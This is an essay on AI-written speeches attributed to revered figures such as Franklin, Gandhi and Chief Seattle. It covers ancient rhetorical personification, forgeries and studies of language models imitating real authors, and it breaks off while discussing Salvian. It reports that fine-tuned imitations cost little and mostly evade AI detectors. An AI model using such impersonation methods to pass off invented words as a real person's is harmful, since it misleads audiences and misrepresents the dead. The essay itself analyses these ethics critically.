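# Putting words in the mouths of revered figures: AI, borrowed authority and persuasion for good ends

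## The question and a worked example

Attributed speech is text that one party writes and presents as the words of another, real person. Playwrights, historians and forgers have all produced it, and doing it well used to take talent and long study of the person's papers. Now anyone with a chatbot can ask for a speech by Gandhi, Martin Luther King or Benjamin Franklin on any subject and have it in seconds. Some of the people who ask are swindlers, but the requests that are difficult to judge come from others, such as teachers, peace campaigners and hospitals. If the cause is good and the speech would win people over to it, should an AI system write it? And how much does it matter whether the audience knows that the supposed speaker never said any of it?

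### Language models and deepfakes

A language model is a program that writes by adding one small piece of text after another, picking each as a likely continuation of what came before. It learns style from billions or trillions of examples rather than from rules people give it. When it makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that, trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry, can recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them. Franklin's prose should be no harder to imitate.

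Imitating people who left less behind takes a little more work. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a system that impersonates the paper's lead author in live chat. He supplied an archive of his old messages, an autobiography, a personality test and an account of his own writing habits. The software finds messages relevant to the current conversation and combines them with the other material into one set of instructions for a general-purpose model. The same method should work for any dead person whose letters survive.

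People were trying to recreate revered figures before today's chatbots existed. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) includes a 2018 recreation of Einstein, made through a semi-automatic artistic production process, and a conversational Leonardo da Vinci from 2023 among its forerunners. For the words alone, a single typed request now replaces much of that work, and the model will stay in character for as long as somebody wants to talk to it.

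The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition does not cover text, so a written speech in Gandhi's name is not a deepfake, however convincing, but a realistic video of him delivering it very probably is. The maker's motives do not matter, because the European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the Act, treats the test as objective and requires no intention to deceive. It also lists digital replicas of dead actors among the things likely to mislead an audience. The duty to label deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

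People already use AI to recreate the dead, often for purposes they think good. Nir Eisikovits and Daniel Feldman, in Religion Unplugged's *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries*, describe a sentencing hearing in May 2025 at which an AI video of Christopher Pelkey, whom a driver had shot dead in 2021, delivered a statement his family had written. The judge reported being deeply moved and imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They also report that the BBC had an artificial Agatha Christie teach a writing course. Divon and Pentzold (2025), in *Artificially alive*, collected 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia, and found dead celebrities performing on stage again, victims of violence giving testimony, and families reviving relatives to talk with them in private. Users of OpenAI's video generator Sora have made clips of King, and an AI-generated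 John Adams has lectured Americans on their founding.

### A charity asks for a speech

Suppose a health charity wants more parents to vaccinate their children. It asks an AI system for a two-minute speech to play at public meetings and post online, with either Franklin or Gandhi as the speaker. The charity is sincere and its medical claims are correct, so nobody can object to the message itself.

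Franklin looks like the easy choice. In his *Autobiography* he writes that he bitterly regretted, and still regretted, not inoculating his four-year-old son, who died of smallpox in 1736. He mentions this for the sake of parents who hold back because they could never forgive themselves if a child died of the procedure. He argues that his own case shows "the regret may be the same either way", so they should choose the safer course. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2014), an American advocacy group, used this passage in a handout that compares his hesitation with that of some parents today.

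Even so, Franklin never mentioned vaccines. Inoculation meant deliberately giving a healthy person a usually mild case of smallpox. Vaccination, which originally used material from cows, dates from 1798, eight years after his death. His reasoning still applies, though. Justman (2021), in *God Helps Them That Help Themselves*, quotes Franklin's statement in his almanac in 1750 that smallpox caught in the ordinary way killed one in seven, while 99 in 100 survived inoculation. Since Franklin recommended a procedure that by his own figures killed one patient in a hundred, he would presumably have welcomed a much safer one. This is a good inference, but only an inference, and it doesn't show what he would have thought about compulsory vaccination or a modern childhood schedule.

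The genuine passage also runs to fewer than ninety words, well under a minute when read aloud. A two-minute speech needs something like 280, so the model would write most of it. The speech might begin, in words invented here for illustration: "I waited for my boy to grow stronger, and the smallpox did not wait." The line is based on fact, but the wording and whatever force it has are not Franklin's. Justman reprints the newspaper notice in which Franklin denied a rumour that inoculation had killed his son, and explained that he had meant to have the child inoculated once he recovered from a long bowel complaint.

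Gandhi, by contrast, called vaccination a "barbarous practice" and "one of the most fatal of all the delusions current in our time" in *A Guide to Health*, which appeared in English in 1921. He blamed smallpox on impure blood and disordered bowels and recommended wrapping the patient in wet sheets. He also objected on religious grounds, because he thought accepting the vaccine meant taking in the poisoned blood of an innocent animal. In 1913 he had already set out the arguments of English opponents of vaccination, including that it was cruel to cows and that the vaccine caused other diseases (*The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi*).

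Gandhi held to this even when smallpox killed three children early in 1930 at his ashram, the religious community he led at Sabarmati. His aide Mahadev Desai recorded the aftermath in a diary, and The Wire Science has published translated extracts. Friends begged Gandhi to tell everyone to vaccinate. He answered that vaccination was a dirty act, equivalent in his eyes to eating beef, and that he could not change his belief just because his own children were dying. He would make the arrangements for parents who felt safer vaccinating, but he would not encourage them. Kantak, a resident of the ashram, remembered him as more troubled in *At Sabarmati*. Gandhi told her late one night that the deaths might be the result of "my ignorance and obstinacy", and the next evening he repeated to the community that he had no faith in vaccination and that parents were free to decide. She was writing about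 a private talk eighteen years later, in 1948, so Desai's record deserves more weight on the exact words. Both accounts agree that Gandhi still did not endorse vaccination, which is the point that matters to the charity. His position was also publicly known at the time. The Feilding Star's *Gandhi and Smallpox* (1930), a news item in a New Zealand paper, described him as a fierce opponent of vaccination.

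A model could use the three deaths and the midnight doubt to write a false speech in which Gandhi declares, again in words made up for illustration, "I was wrong, and the children of my ashram paid for it." He made no such declaration. The charity might reply that he would have changed his mind. He did say that he would keep to his view so long as there was no evidence of a substantive mistake, and by 1980 smallpox was gone from the world. But proof that vaccines work answers only the medical half of his objection. A vaccine made without cattle might or might not have satisfied the other half. No charity would pay for the only speech on the subject that the record supports, in which Gandhi disapproves of vaccination but offers to arrange it for anyone who wants it.

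### Four versions

The same script can reach people in different ways. A frame is anything that shows an audience the words are invented, such as a label, a stage, a costume or a phrase like "if Franklin were here".

In version 1, the charity has a presenter explain before and after the speech that Franklin never gave it and that an AI system wrote it from what he left on the subject. This is open speech, because the audience knows where the words came from. The label has to make clear that the words themselves are AI-written. European law requires disclosure that a deepfake is artificially generated or manipulated, but a viewer who sees only "AI-generated" under a talking Franklin could easily suppose that a computer had animated his portrait and that the text came from one of his letters.

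In version 2, the charity posts the speech without a frame, as something Franklin or Gandhi really said, and the audience believes it. This makes it passed-off speech. A realistic video of this kind would break the European labelling rule, but a written text might not. The Commission's guidelines cover AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but they exempt text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. If a charity employee read the fake Gandhi letter through and approved it, that might satisfy the rule, though other laws could still apply.

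Version 3 starts out as version 1, but then someone who liked the speech cuts out the best forty seconds, without the presenter, and sends the clip to a parents' group. The charity has lied to no one, yet the people in that group believe exactly what the victims of version 2 believe. The Commission does not expect those who publish deepfakes to plan for sharing by others beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee, and gives the example of a video on a subscriber-only page. A charity that posts a clip on social media in the hope that people will share it has a weaker excuse for not foreseeing this.

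Version 4 is a chatbot that plays Franklin and answers each parent's worries differently. A mother who fears side effects hears about Franklin's dead son. A father who distrusts doctors gets a joke from the almanac, such as "God heals, and the Doctor takes the Fees", which Franklin did print, and then a nudge towards the clinic. Nobody at the charity reads these answers before they go out. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), on museum chatbots that play people from the past, argues that such systems cannot be relied on to give true answers and that attempts to make them more reliable may spoil the lifelike conversation that draws visitors in. A conversation can also continue long after the chatbot's opening notice. The Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough in most cases but expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health advice.

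### Who has a stake, and in what

The audience in this example is mostly parents, who need accurate advice and are entitled to make up their own minds about it. The figure, Franklin or Gandhi, held views and earned a reputation, and can no longer correct anyone. The speech also affects the people who keep the figure's memory: descendants, estates, museums, the editors of collected works, and in Gandhi's case followers for whom his words carry religious weight. They will have to answer letters asking where the vaccination speech is printed. The wider public, most of whom never hear the speech, includes readers who will find a stray line from it in a list of quotations, and other health campaigns, which will lose trust if people discover the speech is fake. It also includes the children, whose protection is the best reason for writing the speech.

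People arguing about such cases tend to treat three questions as one: whether the speech is false, whether it is manipulative, and whether it wrongs the figure. The speech can be false about who said it, about what the figure believed, or about medicine.

| | Did he say it? | Did he believe it? | Is the medical advice sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's own passage about his son | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its time |
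| Speech for vaccination, passed off as Franklin's | No | Probably would have | Yes |
| Gandhi's own chapter on smallpox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speech for vaccination, passed off as Gandhi's | No | No | Yes |

The third row counts against the view that authentic quotation is always the safe choice, because a parent who reads Gandhi's real words gets worse medical advice than one who believes the fake ones.

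Manipulation is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, and a message's column in the table doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. Many people would object if the charity played Franklin's genuine words over a picture of a small coffin to a mother whose baby is in hospital. Eisikovits and Feldman draw a similar distinction in their Religion Unplugged essay. They imagine a deepfake of King urging a divided country to unite, and they doubt that anyone knows what he would have thought of its present quarrels. But they argue that even if the message matched his views, the worry about manipulation would remain, because the deepfake works by its emotional power.

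The wrong to the figure can also occur without deception or manipulation. With a label that nobody could miss, the Gandhi speech in version 1 would deceive no one, and a sober script need not manipulate anyone. But the charity would still have made him recommend vaccination, which he compared to eating beef and refused to recommend in the weeks when children he loved were dying of smallpox. Whether anyone can wrong a dead man is a separate dispute, which the label does not help settle.

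## Speaking in another person's voice: the rhetorical theory

Pupils in Greek and Roman schools had to write speeches in other people's voices, such as what Achilles would say over the body of his friend Patroclus, or what the Persian king Cyrus would say as he marched against the Massagetae. Kennedy's *Progymnasmata* (2003) translates the main Greek handbooks of these exercises and traces their use in European schools down to the early modern period. A charity that asks an AI system for a speech by Franklin is setting it much the same exercise. The ancient teachers' advice is still useful, though they cared more about whether a speech would work than about whether anyone should give it.

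### The terms

Prosopopoeia, or personification, is the figure in which a speaker gives a voice to someone absent or dead, or to a thing such as a city. Ethopoeia means composing a speech to fit a particular person's character and situation. Some teachers used a separate word, eidolopoeia or "image-making", for giving speech to the dead. Sermocinatio is a Latin term for an invented conversation between people.

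Ancient rhetoricians never agreed on how to name the different kinds of speech in character. Theon, who probably wrote in the first century AD, used prosopopoeia for all of them. A later handbook, attributed perhaps wrongly to Hermogenes, sorts speeches by speaker. It uses ethopoeia for a real person, such as Hector's wife Andromache, prosopopoeia for a thing, as when the orator Aristides had the Sea address the Athenians, and eidolopoeia for the dead. Aphthonius, in the fourth century, kept the three terms but distinguished them by how much the writer has to invent. In the translation on the teaching site *Ancient Rhetoric*, ethopoeia has a known speaker, such as Heracles, whose character the writer invents. Eidolopoeia has a known speaker who is dead and can no longer talk, and prosopopoeia has a personified thing, for which the writer invents everything. Nicolaus, a century later, knew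 of teachers who reserved prosopopoeia for speeches that specify the person and the circumstances, which is close to what the Hermogenes handbook means by ethopoeia.

Critics disagreed about how to classify Aristides' reply to Plato, in which four dead Athenian statesmen answer for themselves. The Hermogenes handbook cites it as eidolopoeia, the form that gives speech to the dead. But according to an ancient note that Kennedy reports, a critic called Sopatros objected that Aristides had shown the men alive. Mayfield, a modern scholar, groups all these forms under the term "rhetorical ventriloquism".

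Aphthonius would class an invented speech by Franklin or Gandhi as eidolopoeia, speech given to the dead. His classification is the most useful here because it suggests why a writer has less freedom with them than with Heracles. Readers can compare the invented speech with the letters these men left.

The handbooks also explain how to write such a speech. Theon tells the writer to settle the speaker's age and social status, the occasion, the place, the listeners and the subject before choosing any words. He says a Spartan should speak briefly and clearly, and an Athenian at length. In the Hermogenes handbook, the speech starts with the present trouble, goes back to happier times, then turns to what is coming. Aphthonius's model speech for Niobe, whose children the gods have killed, roughly follows this order. Nicolaus adds that the sentences should be short and plain, since a mourner who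 works at beautiful wording will not seem to have suffered. Franklin's speech could follow the same plan, starting with a father who has lost his son, going back to the months in which he put off the procedure, and ending with the choice that other parents have yet to make.

### Quintilian's advice

The best guide to how orators used the figure to persuade juries, rather than as a school exercise, is the Roman teacher Quintilian. Harold Butler translated his first-century textbook, *Institutio Oratoria*, into English from 1920. Quintilian calls personification a bold figure that, in Cicero's opinion, takes more effort than the milder ones. He values it for the variety and life it gives a speech.

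An orator can speak in another person's voice to reveal what his opponents are thinking, as though they were talking to themselves. Quintilian warns that this will convince people only if the thoughts are ones the opponents "may reasonably be supposed to have had in their minds". The orator can also invent conversations, and can put advice, reproach, complaint, praise or pity into the mouths of "appropriate persons". Quintilian doesn't say what makes a person appropriate, but Theon's checklist gives some idea. Quintilian's own examples give more, since he allows the orator to bring gods down from heaven, raise the dead and let cities speak.

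Some authorities used "prosopopoeia" only when both the speaker and the words were fictitious, and called invented conversations between people dialogue, or sermocinatio. Quintilian uses "prosopopoeia" for both, arguing that anyone who imagines a speech must also imagine somebody giving it.

If the speaker is something that cannot talk, the orator may soften the figure with a conditional. Cicero did so in his speech against the conspirator Catiline, where he imagines the rebuke he would receive "if my country" were to address him. Elsewhere in the speech he has the country plead with Catiline directly, without the "if", though he adds that she does so silently. For Franklin, the "if" has a further use that Quintilian did not need to mention, which is to show that the words are not a quotation. Nobody will make that mistake about a country, which has never written anything, but Franklin wrote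 so much that "Franklin tells us" could easily pass for a report of something in his papers.

Quintilian then warns that things that are false and incredible by nature demand a lot of a speaker, because they either move the audience with exceptional force, being "beyond the truth", or strike it as "empty nothings". A talking portrait, such as an AI-made Franklin at a parents' meeting, carries the same risk, because its script may make some parents cry and others laugh.

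In the rest of the passage, Quintilian describes related devices. An orator can invent documents as well as speeches. Asinius, defending a woman named Liburnia, made up a mock will imitating the wording of one the prosecution had just read out, which Quintilian thinks comes close to parody. An orator can also give a voice to Virtue or Death, or to an unnamed objector ("some one will say"). Historians do something similar when they report arguments in indirect speech, as Livy does for the envoys of Romulus.

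All of this is advice about what succeeds. Quintilian wants invented thoughts to be plausible because implausible ones fail to persuade, and a forger wants plausibility for the same reason. The figure was honest in a Roman court because the audience was watching the orator speak in another person's voice, which Quintilian could take for granted.

### Appius Claudius rebukes Clodia

Quintilian illustrates "fictitious speeches of historical persons" with a passage from Cicero's defence of Marcus Caelius Rufus in 56 BC. Kennedy thinks it is probably the best eidolopoeia in ancient oratory. The prosecution alleged that Caelius had taken gold from Clodia, a widow from one of Rome's grandest families, and had then tried to poison her. Cicero replied that the whole case depended on her, and set out to destroy her credibility.

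In the translation on Attalus, a website of ancient texts, Cicero asks Clodia whether she would like him to deal with her in the severe old manner or in a modern one. For the old manner he will have to call up someone from the dead to "speak for me", so that she doesn't get angry with Cicero himself. He chooses her ancestor Appius Claudius the Blind, because Appius won't have to see her. Appius was consul in 307 and 296 BC and built Rome's first aqueduct and the Appian Way. In the speech Cicero gives him, Appius reminds Clodia of the consuls in her family, asks what business she had with a man barely out of his teens, and demands to know whether he built his road so that she could ride up and down it with other women's husbands.

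The attack would have carried less weight in Cicero's own voice. He had no consuls among his ancestors, and he was an open enemy of Clodia's brother Publius Clodius, who had driven him into exile two years before. He also concedes in the speech that it is bad manners to bring a Roman matron's name into court. Appius has none of these handicaps and can scold Clodia as the head of a family scolds a member who has disgraced it. Nobody else could complain so personally about what she did on the Appian Way. Classicists at UCLA note that the device also brought the orator close to acting and encouraged a grander delivery.

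No juror can have believed that he was hearing Appius, who had died more than two centuries earlier. Cicero announces the ghost, chooses him in front of the jury and introduces his words as "something about like this". The ghost then talks about Caelius and Clodia's late husband, whom the real Appius could not have known. After the ghost's speech, Cicero tells Clodia that he is no longer speaking through anyone else. The occasion also helped, because the court was sitting on a holiday, as the introduction to the translated extract *Rome 56 B.C. (Cicero, Pro Caelio 13-16)* notes. Worlds of Roman Women's *Notes to Cicero, Pro Caelio 33-34* describe the impersonation as playful and in the spirit of the games then under way.

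Cicero was open about speaking in another person's voice, but he was still unfair to Clodia. Worlds of Roman Women calls his portrait of her a caricature, designed to appeal to the jurors' prejudices and get Caelius acquitted. People can know who wrote a speech and still form a false picture of the person it attacks.

Cicero then jokes that perhaps it was a mistake to bring in such an august figure, because Appius might suddenly turn on Caelius as well. He has a defence of Caelius ready, but he is right about Appius. A stern old censor who disapproved of Clodia's affair would also disapprove of the young man she had it with, and a speaker who borrows such a man's voice should expect that it may also hurt his own case. Cicero next sends Appius away and speaks as Clodia's brother, who was still alive. The brother advises her to find another young man by the Tiber, and nobody would have taken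 this for his considered opinion either.

### Thucydides and the speeches in history books

Historians faced a harder case, because their readers wanted to know what people had really said. Near the start of *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by Charles Foster Smith from 1919), Thucydides explains that he had heard some of the speeches himself and had others from informants, but neither he nor they could remember the exact words. So he gave each speaker the sentiments that seemed to him "most befitting the occasion", while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what the speaker had actually said. He followed a stricter rule for events, and did not write down what merely seemed probable.

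Thucydides' two standards for speeches can conflict, because a speaker may argue badly or miss the point and so not say what suited the occasion. The conflict remains in Rex Warner's translation, which CAMWS, an American association of classicists, prints beside Richard Crawley's. In Warner's version, Thucydides makes the speakers say what "was called for by each situation" while keeping to the general sense of what was said. Readers cannot tell which sentences in a speech come from memory and which from Thucydides' judgement of the situation. He disclosed his method only once, in an introduction, so anyone who meets one of the speeches in an anthology will miss the disclosure.

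Even so, his rule about keeping to the general sense is stricter than anything in Quintilian, and only one of the charity's two speeches can follow it. The Franklin speech can keep to the general sense of his views on inoculation, but Gandhi's views on vaccination itself were the opposite of what the charity wants.

### Quotation, fiction, parody and impersonation

Personification is closely related to several other techniques, and people who defend an attributed speech often shift from one to another. The table uses Franklin as the example for each.

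| Form | Example | Whose wording? | What the audience takes it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | His printed sentence about regret | Franklin's | His words |
| Paraphrase | "Franklin wrote that he regretted the delay" | The reporter's | His view in other words |
| Open personification | "If Franklin were here, he might tell you this" | The writer's | A guess at what he would say |
| Fiction | A novel in which he visits a modern clinic | The writer's | A story |
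| Parody | A mock almanac full of doubtful medical proverbs | The writer's | A joke about his manner |
| Impersonation | A newly "discovered" letter | The writer's | His words |

Butler's translation of Quintilian uses "impersonation" for the open figure, but in ordinary English the word now suggests passing oneself off as somebody else, which is its sense in the last row. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) puts medieval political forgeries in this tradition, along with the British murder case of Jenny Nicholl, whose killer sent text messages posing as her.

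Readers can check a paraphrase against the record and find it wrong, but a personification goes beyond the record on purpose, so they can only judge whether it is a good guess. The charity wants parents to act on the speech and to give it weight because it is in Franklin's voice, so it owes them a reason to think he would have agreed. Calling the speech fiction wouldn't remove this obligation. Novelists may have Franklin do whatever they like, but they don't expect readers to vaccinate a child because a character recommended it.

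### When is a personification fair?

Cicero, Quintilian and Thucydides together suggest four conditions for speaking in another person's voice, although none of them laid these down as moral rules. The audience should be able to tell throughout the speech that somebody else wrote it. The evidence about the figure should support what the speech has him say. He should have some real connection with the subject. And the speech should keep the parts of his outlook that are inconvenient to the writer, as Appius's disapproval of Caelius was to Cicero.

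Franklin's speech can meet all four if a presenter frames it as version 1 requires. The most likely failure is that the script would oversimplify his argument. Theon advises anyone writing an exhortation to promise that the deed will bring no regret, but Franklin argued that a parent may regret either choice. A fair script would keep that point, have him admit that vaccines carry some risk, as he did for inoculation, and leave out compulsory vaccination.

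Gandhi's speech fails the second condition, however it is labelled. The charity could try asking, as a schoolmaster would have, what Gandhi would say on learning that smallpox had been eradicated. This is a proper exercise, but two good pupils could write opposite answers, and the charity would be choosing the one it liked and presenting it as Gandhi's.

If the charity is set on using Gandhi, it could do so better through sermocinatio. The script could stage an open conversation in which Gandhi makes his real objections, including the religious one, and Franklin answers with his son's death from smallpox and his figures on inoculation. Each man would then say something the record supports. Some health workers would reasonably hesitate to present Gandhi's medical errors at a parents' meeting, and a doctor would have to be part of the conversation to correct those errors.

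### What a language model does with the exercise

A pupil who followed Theon would think about the speaker before writing. A language model may go straight to the speech, and then everything in the request affects which words it is likely to choose. The name Franklin makes his turns of phrase and the facts of his life more likely, and the words "in favour of vaccination" make arguments for vaccination more likely. These influences agree for Franklin but conflict for Gandhi, and a model that follows instructions closely will tend to use Gandhi's style to argue for the conclusion the user requested. A user can get a better result by having the model look up what Gandhi thought of vaccination before it writes, but the charity's request doesn't include that step.

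The simplest way to make the likeness closer is to put samples of the person's writing into the request. The live-chat system in *Who are you?* adds personality and biography, much as Theon would have advised. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on one person's writings so that its internal connections shift towards that person's habits. These methods teach a model how someone wrote and what happened to him, but they help with his opinions only so far as the material contains them.

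In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Then they asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

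The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected about 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants, who were asked to pick out a human philosopher's answer, scored close to chance. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The experiment didn't test whether the model agreed with Dennett, and he would not have accepted some of the answers that fooled people. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that presenting such output as a quotation would arguably be a kind of counterfeiting.

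Later experiments have mostly tested style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning writers in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations on style (an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 would mean no preference), while general readers had no clear preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of those writers, the experts' preference reversed. The researchers estimate that expert readers would pick the AI version as closer in style 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal among expert readers, some of whom were shaken to learn that they had preferred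 the AI's writing.

The fine-tuned models cost a median of $81 per author, and a leading AI detector flagged only 3% of their passages, compared with 97% of those from models given only instructions and examples. The amount of an author's work available for training made little difference within the range tested. These models were of the GPT-4o generation, and today's are far stronger. Readers compared the models' passages with other imitations, never with the author's own prose, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would mistake the output for the author's writing. Imitating Gandhi is further complicated because he wrote much of his work in Gujarati. For authors who wrote in other languages, Chakrabarty and colleagues used a single translator to keep the voice consistent. A model trained on English versions of Gandhi by several translators would partly imitate the translators.

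Other researchers have run a harder test, trying imitations on people who know the person being imitated. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes one such test, IMPersona, in which models that had learned from participants' text messages chatted with the participants' acquaintances about questions such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. How often two people texted each other and how much they had used AI before best predicted whether the acquaintance would catch the imitation. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a law paper, cites a "personal Turing test" in which imitations deceived acquaintances 48.3% of the time. The parents at the charity's meeting have never had a message from Franklin, so they would be easier to fool than these acquaintances. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, which tests imitation from a single writing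 sample, recommends repeating such tests regularly as models improve.

There is less evidence on opinions, and it is less favourable to the models. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews work in which models matched people's answers fairly well on moral judgements and in economic games, but that work mostly concerns groups. It also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 was given extensive biographical information about one person and failed to reproduce that person's answers to psychological questionnaires. GPT-4 is an old model too, and a current one might do better.

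The closest parallel to the charity's problem comes from politics. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models play real politicians to predict their votes. Some of the models' arguments drew on true details of a politician's life and sounded plausible, yet supported a position the politician had not taken in the vote. A speech in which Gandhi recommends vaccination because of the three deaths at his ashram would have the same fault, and a parent who looked up the deaths would find they had happened.

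## Well-meant inventions that were taken for real speeches

Pseudepigraphy means publishing one's own text under the name of a more respected author. In *My Lecture in Quebec*, the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman gives the example of writing a book himself and claiming to be Stephen King. A pen name is different. If he wrote as "Marcus Batheltron", his example in *A Forger Who Was Caught*, the name would add nothing to the book because nobody has heard of Marcus Batheltron.

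Pseudepigraphy differs from open personification in that its effect depends on the audience not knowing who wrote the text. When Cicero spoke as the ghost of Appius Claudius, the jurors knew they were hearing Cicero, and the speech still affected them. A forged letter from an apostle would lose most of its force if the forger signed it with his own name. Because the distinction depends on what the audience knows and not on what the writer intended, an openly invented speech can become a passed-off one, with its text unchanged, when it reaches an audience that doesn't know who wrote it.

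### Chief Seattle's speech

Seattle (died 1866) led the Suquamish and Duwamish peoples of Puget Sound, in what is now Washington State. Isaac Stevens, the territory's first American governor, met him more than once in 1854 and 1855, when the government wanted land for settlers. Seattle certainly spoke at some of these meetings, in his own language, Lushootseed. *Thus Spoke Chief Seattle* (Clark, 1985), an article by a US National Archives staff member, quotes a surveyor who remembered him making "a great speech" of goodwill towards the whites in March 1854. But officials wrote down his words only once, at a treaty council in January 1855. There he called Stevens his father, promised lasting friendship with the Americans, and said he always wanted to get medicine from a Dr Maynard.

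Henry Smith, a doctor and amateur poet who had settled in the area, first published the famous speech in a Seattle newspaper in October 1887. He said he had reconstructed it from notes taken more than thirty years earlier. In Smith's version, the chief accepts that his people are few and may die out, asks that they keep access to their graves, and warns that the shores will always "swarm with the invisible dead" of his tribe.

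Clark found good reasons for doubt. Smith's name is missing from the lists of those present at the two best-documented meetings, nobody has found his notes, and neither the official interpreter nor Maynard's widow remembered any such speech. Clark's verdict was "not proven". The Museum of History and Industry in Seattle observes that the peoples of Puget Sound did not speak in Smith's flowery style, though it allows that he may have kept the gist. A Suquamish spokesperson, however, has said that Smith consulted the tribe's elders many times before he published. If that tradition is right, Smith's text has an authority that no search of government files could confirm. Kerr's *Oft-quoted "Speech" of Chief Seattle a Myth* repeats a different story, in which Smith visited the chief himself over the following decades to get the words right, but Seattle lived for only about twelve years after the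 speech.

Later writers kept changing the speech. A county history of 1929 added the ending, "There is no death. Only a change of worlds." Clark traced that ending only as far as a pamphlet that had copied it. In the late 1960s the classicist William Arrowsmith rewrote Smith's version in plainer English. His friend Ted Perry heard him read it at an environmental event in 1970 and decided to write a new, similar speech for *Home*, a film about the environment that the Southern Baptist Radio and Television Commission was producing.

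Perry (1972), in *Chief Seattle's Speech*, written for a film, has the chief reply to an offer from Washington for his people's land by asking how anyone can buy or sell the sky. The best-known line, "The earth does not belong to man; man belongs to the earth", also dates from the film. Perry expected a writing credit, but the producer, John Stevens, left it out without asking him because he thought the words would seem more authentic if presented as Seattle's own. Stevens also added references to God, and the sentence "I am a savage and do not understand", to satisfy the Baptists who were funding the film. To promote it, its backers sent out 18,000 copies of a poster with the text printed over a picture of the chief.

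Few people remember the film, but the poster's text spread quickly. In November 1972 the magazine *Environmental Action* printed a version as a letter from Seattle to President Franklin Pierce. Its editor had got it from a campaigner at Friends of the Earth, who said he had seen it in a Native American newspaper. *Interpretations of Chief siaʔɬ's speech and character* (Welch, 2024) mentions a shortened version from the 1974 Expo in Spokane. Teachers used the letter in environmental courses, and according to Kerr, admirers in Europe founded Chief Seattle societies. Joseph Campbell, the popular writer on mythology, also believed the letter was real, as the Washington State Library's *Chief Seattle Speech* notes.

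As early as January 1975, Janice Krenmayr wrote in a Seattle newspaper tracing the text back from one magazine to another. Clark later explained that the letter could not be real because Seattle could not write, and a letter from him to the president would have passed through several government offices, none of which has any trace of it. The letter's supposed author also complains about white men shooting buffalo from trains, although Seattle never left the land west of the Cascade Mountains and never saw a railway. In 1987 the German scholar Rudolf Kaiser reprinted the script under Perry's name, and two years later the makers of a radio documentary found 86 versions of the speech.

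Perry blamed himself as well as the producer. He later wrote, "I should not have used the name of an actual human being", and called it "pure hubris if not racist" to put words in the mouth of a Native American he knew so little about.

### What the cause gained

Environmentalists got a text that people wanted to read aloud and hang on the wall, which a film by an unknown scriptwriter would probably not have given them. The text's effects are much harder to identify. Clark credits a version of the letter with turning William O. Douglas, a future Supreme Court justice, into a lifelong campaigner for the environment. But Douglas joined the Court in 1939, more than thirty years before the letter existed, so if any text inspired him, it must have been an earlier one. The exposure also did some harm. In 1992 *Newsweek* ran an article on the fake under a headline that warned against "false eco-prophets".

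Clark thought the false attribution ruined the speech: "Noble thoughts based on a lie lose their nobility." This goes too far, because Perry's case for looking after the land is as good or bad as it would be under his own name. Clark is right, though, that the text is useless as evidence of how a Native American leader understood nature in the 1850s, which is what many people quoted it to show. It can only show how a scriptwriter imagined this in the 1970s.

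The invented Seattle almost obscured the real one. Like other leaders in the region, he led raids and enslaved captives as a younger man. After a son died in battle, he became a Catholic and allied himself with the settlers. He was the first to sign the treaty of 1855, which gave up about 2.5 million acres, and he lost the support of many Duwamish as a result. He passed intelligence to the Americans in the war that followed, and afterwards asked for clemency for the defeated leaders. In 1865 the town that bore his name banned Native Americans from living there unless a white settler housed and employed them, and he had to leave.

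Readers could learn from those choices, and from arguing over whether they were wise, but the chief in Perry's version made none of them. Even Smith's version, whatever its accuracy, is mainly about conquest and what the conquerors owe to the people they displaced. Perry's readers concluded that they should take better care of the earth, but this did not change anyone's treaty rights.

### Salvian defends "Timothy"

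Unlike Perry, who wanted his name on his work, Salvian, a priest in Marseille, deliberately left his off. The reasons he gave amount to a defence of false attribution in a good cause. Around 440 he issued a tract attacking greedy Christians, including bishops, who left their money to the rich instead of the poor. It opens like a New Testament letter, with greetings to the whole Church from "Timothy, the least of the servants of God". Most readers would have thought of the Timothy who travelled with the apostle Paul.

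Salonius, a bishop and former pupil of Salvian, evidently suspected him and asked for an explanation. He worried that people would class the tract with the apocrypha, books of doubtful authorship that the Church did not accept as scripture. Haefner (1934), in *A Unique Source for the Study of Ancient Pseudonymity*, knew of no document besides Salvian's reply in which an ancient writer defends his own use of a false name. In the full reply, which Pearse (2013) reprints in *Salvian, Letter 9, to Salonius*, Salvian refers to the author throughout as somebody else.

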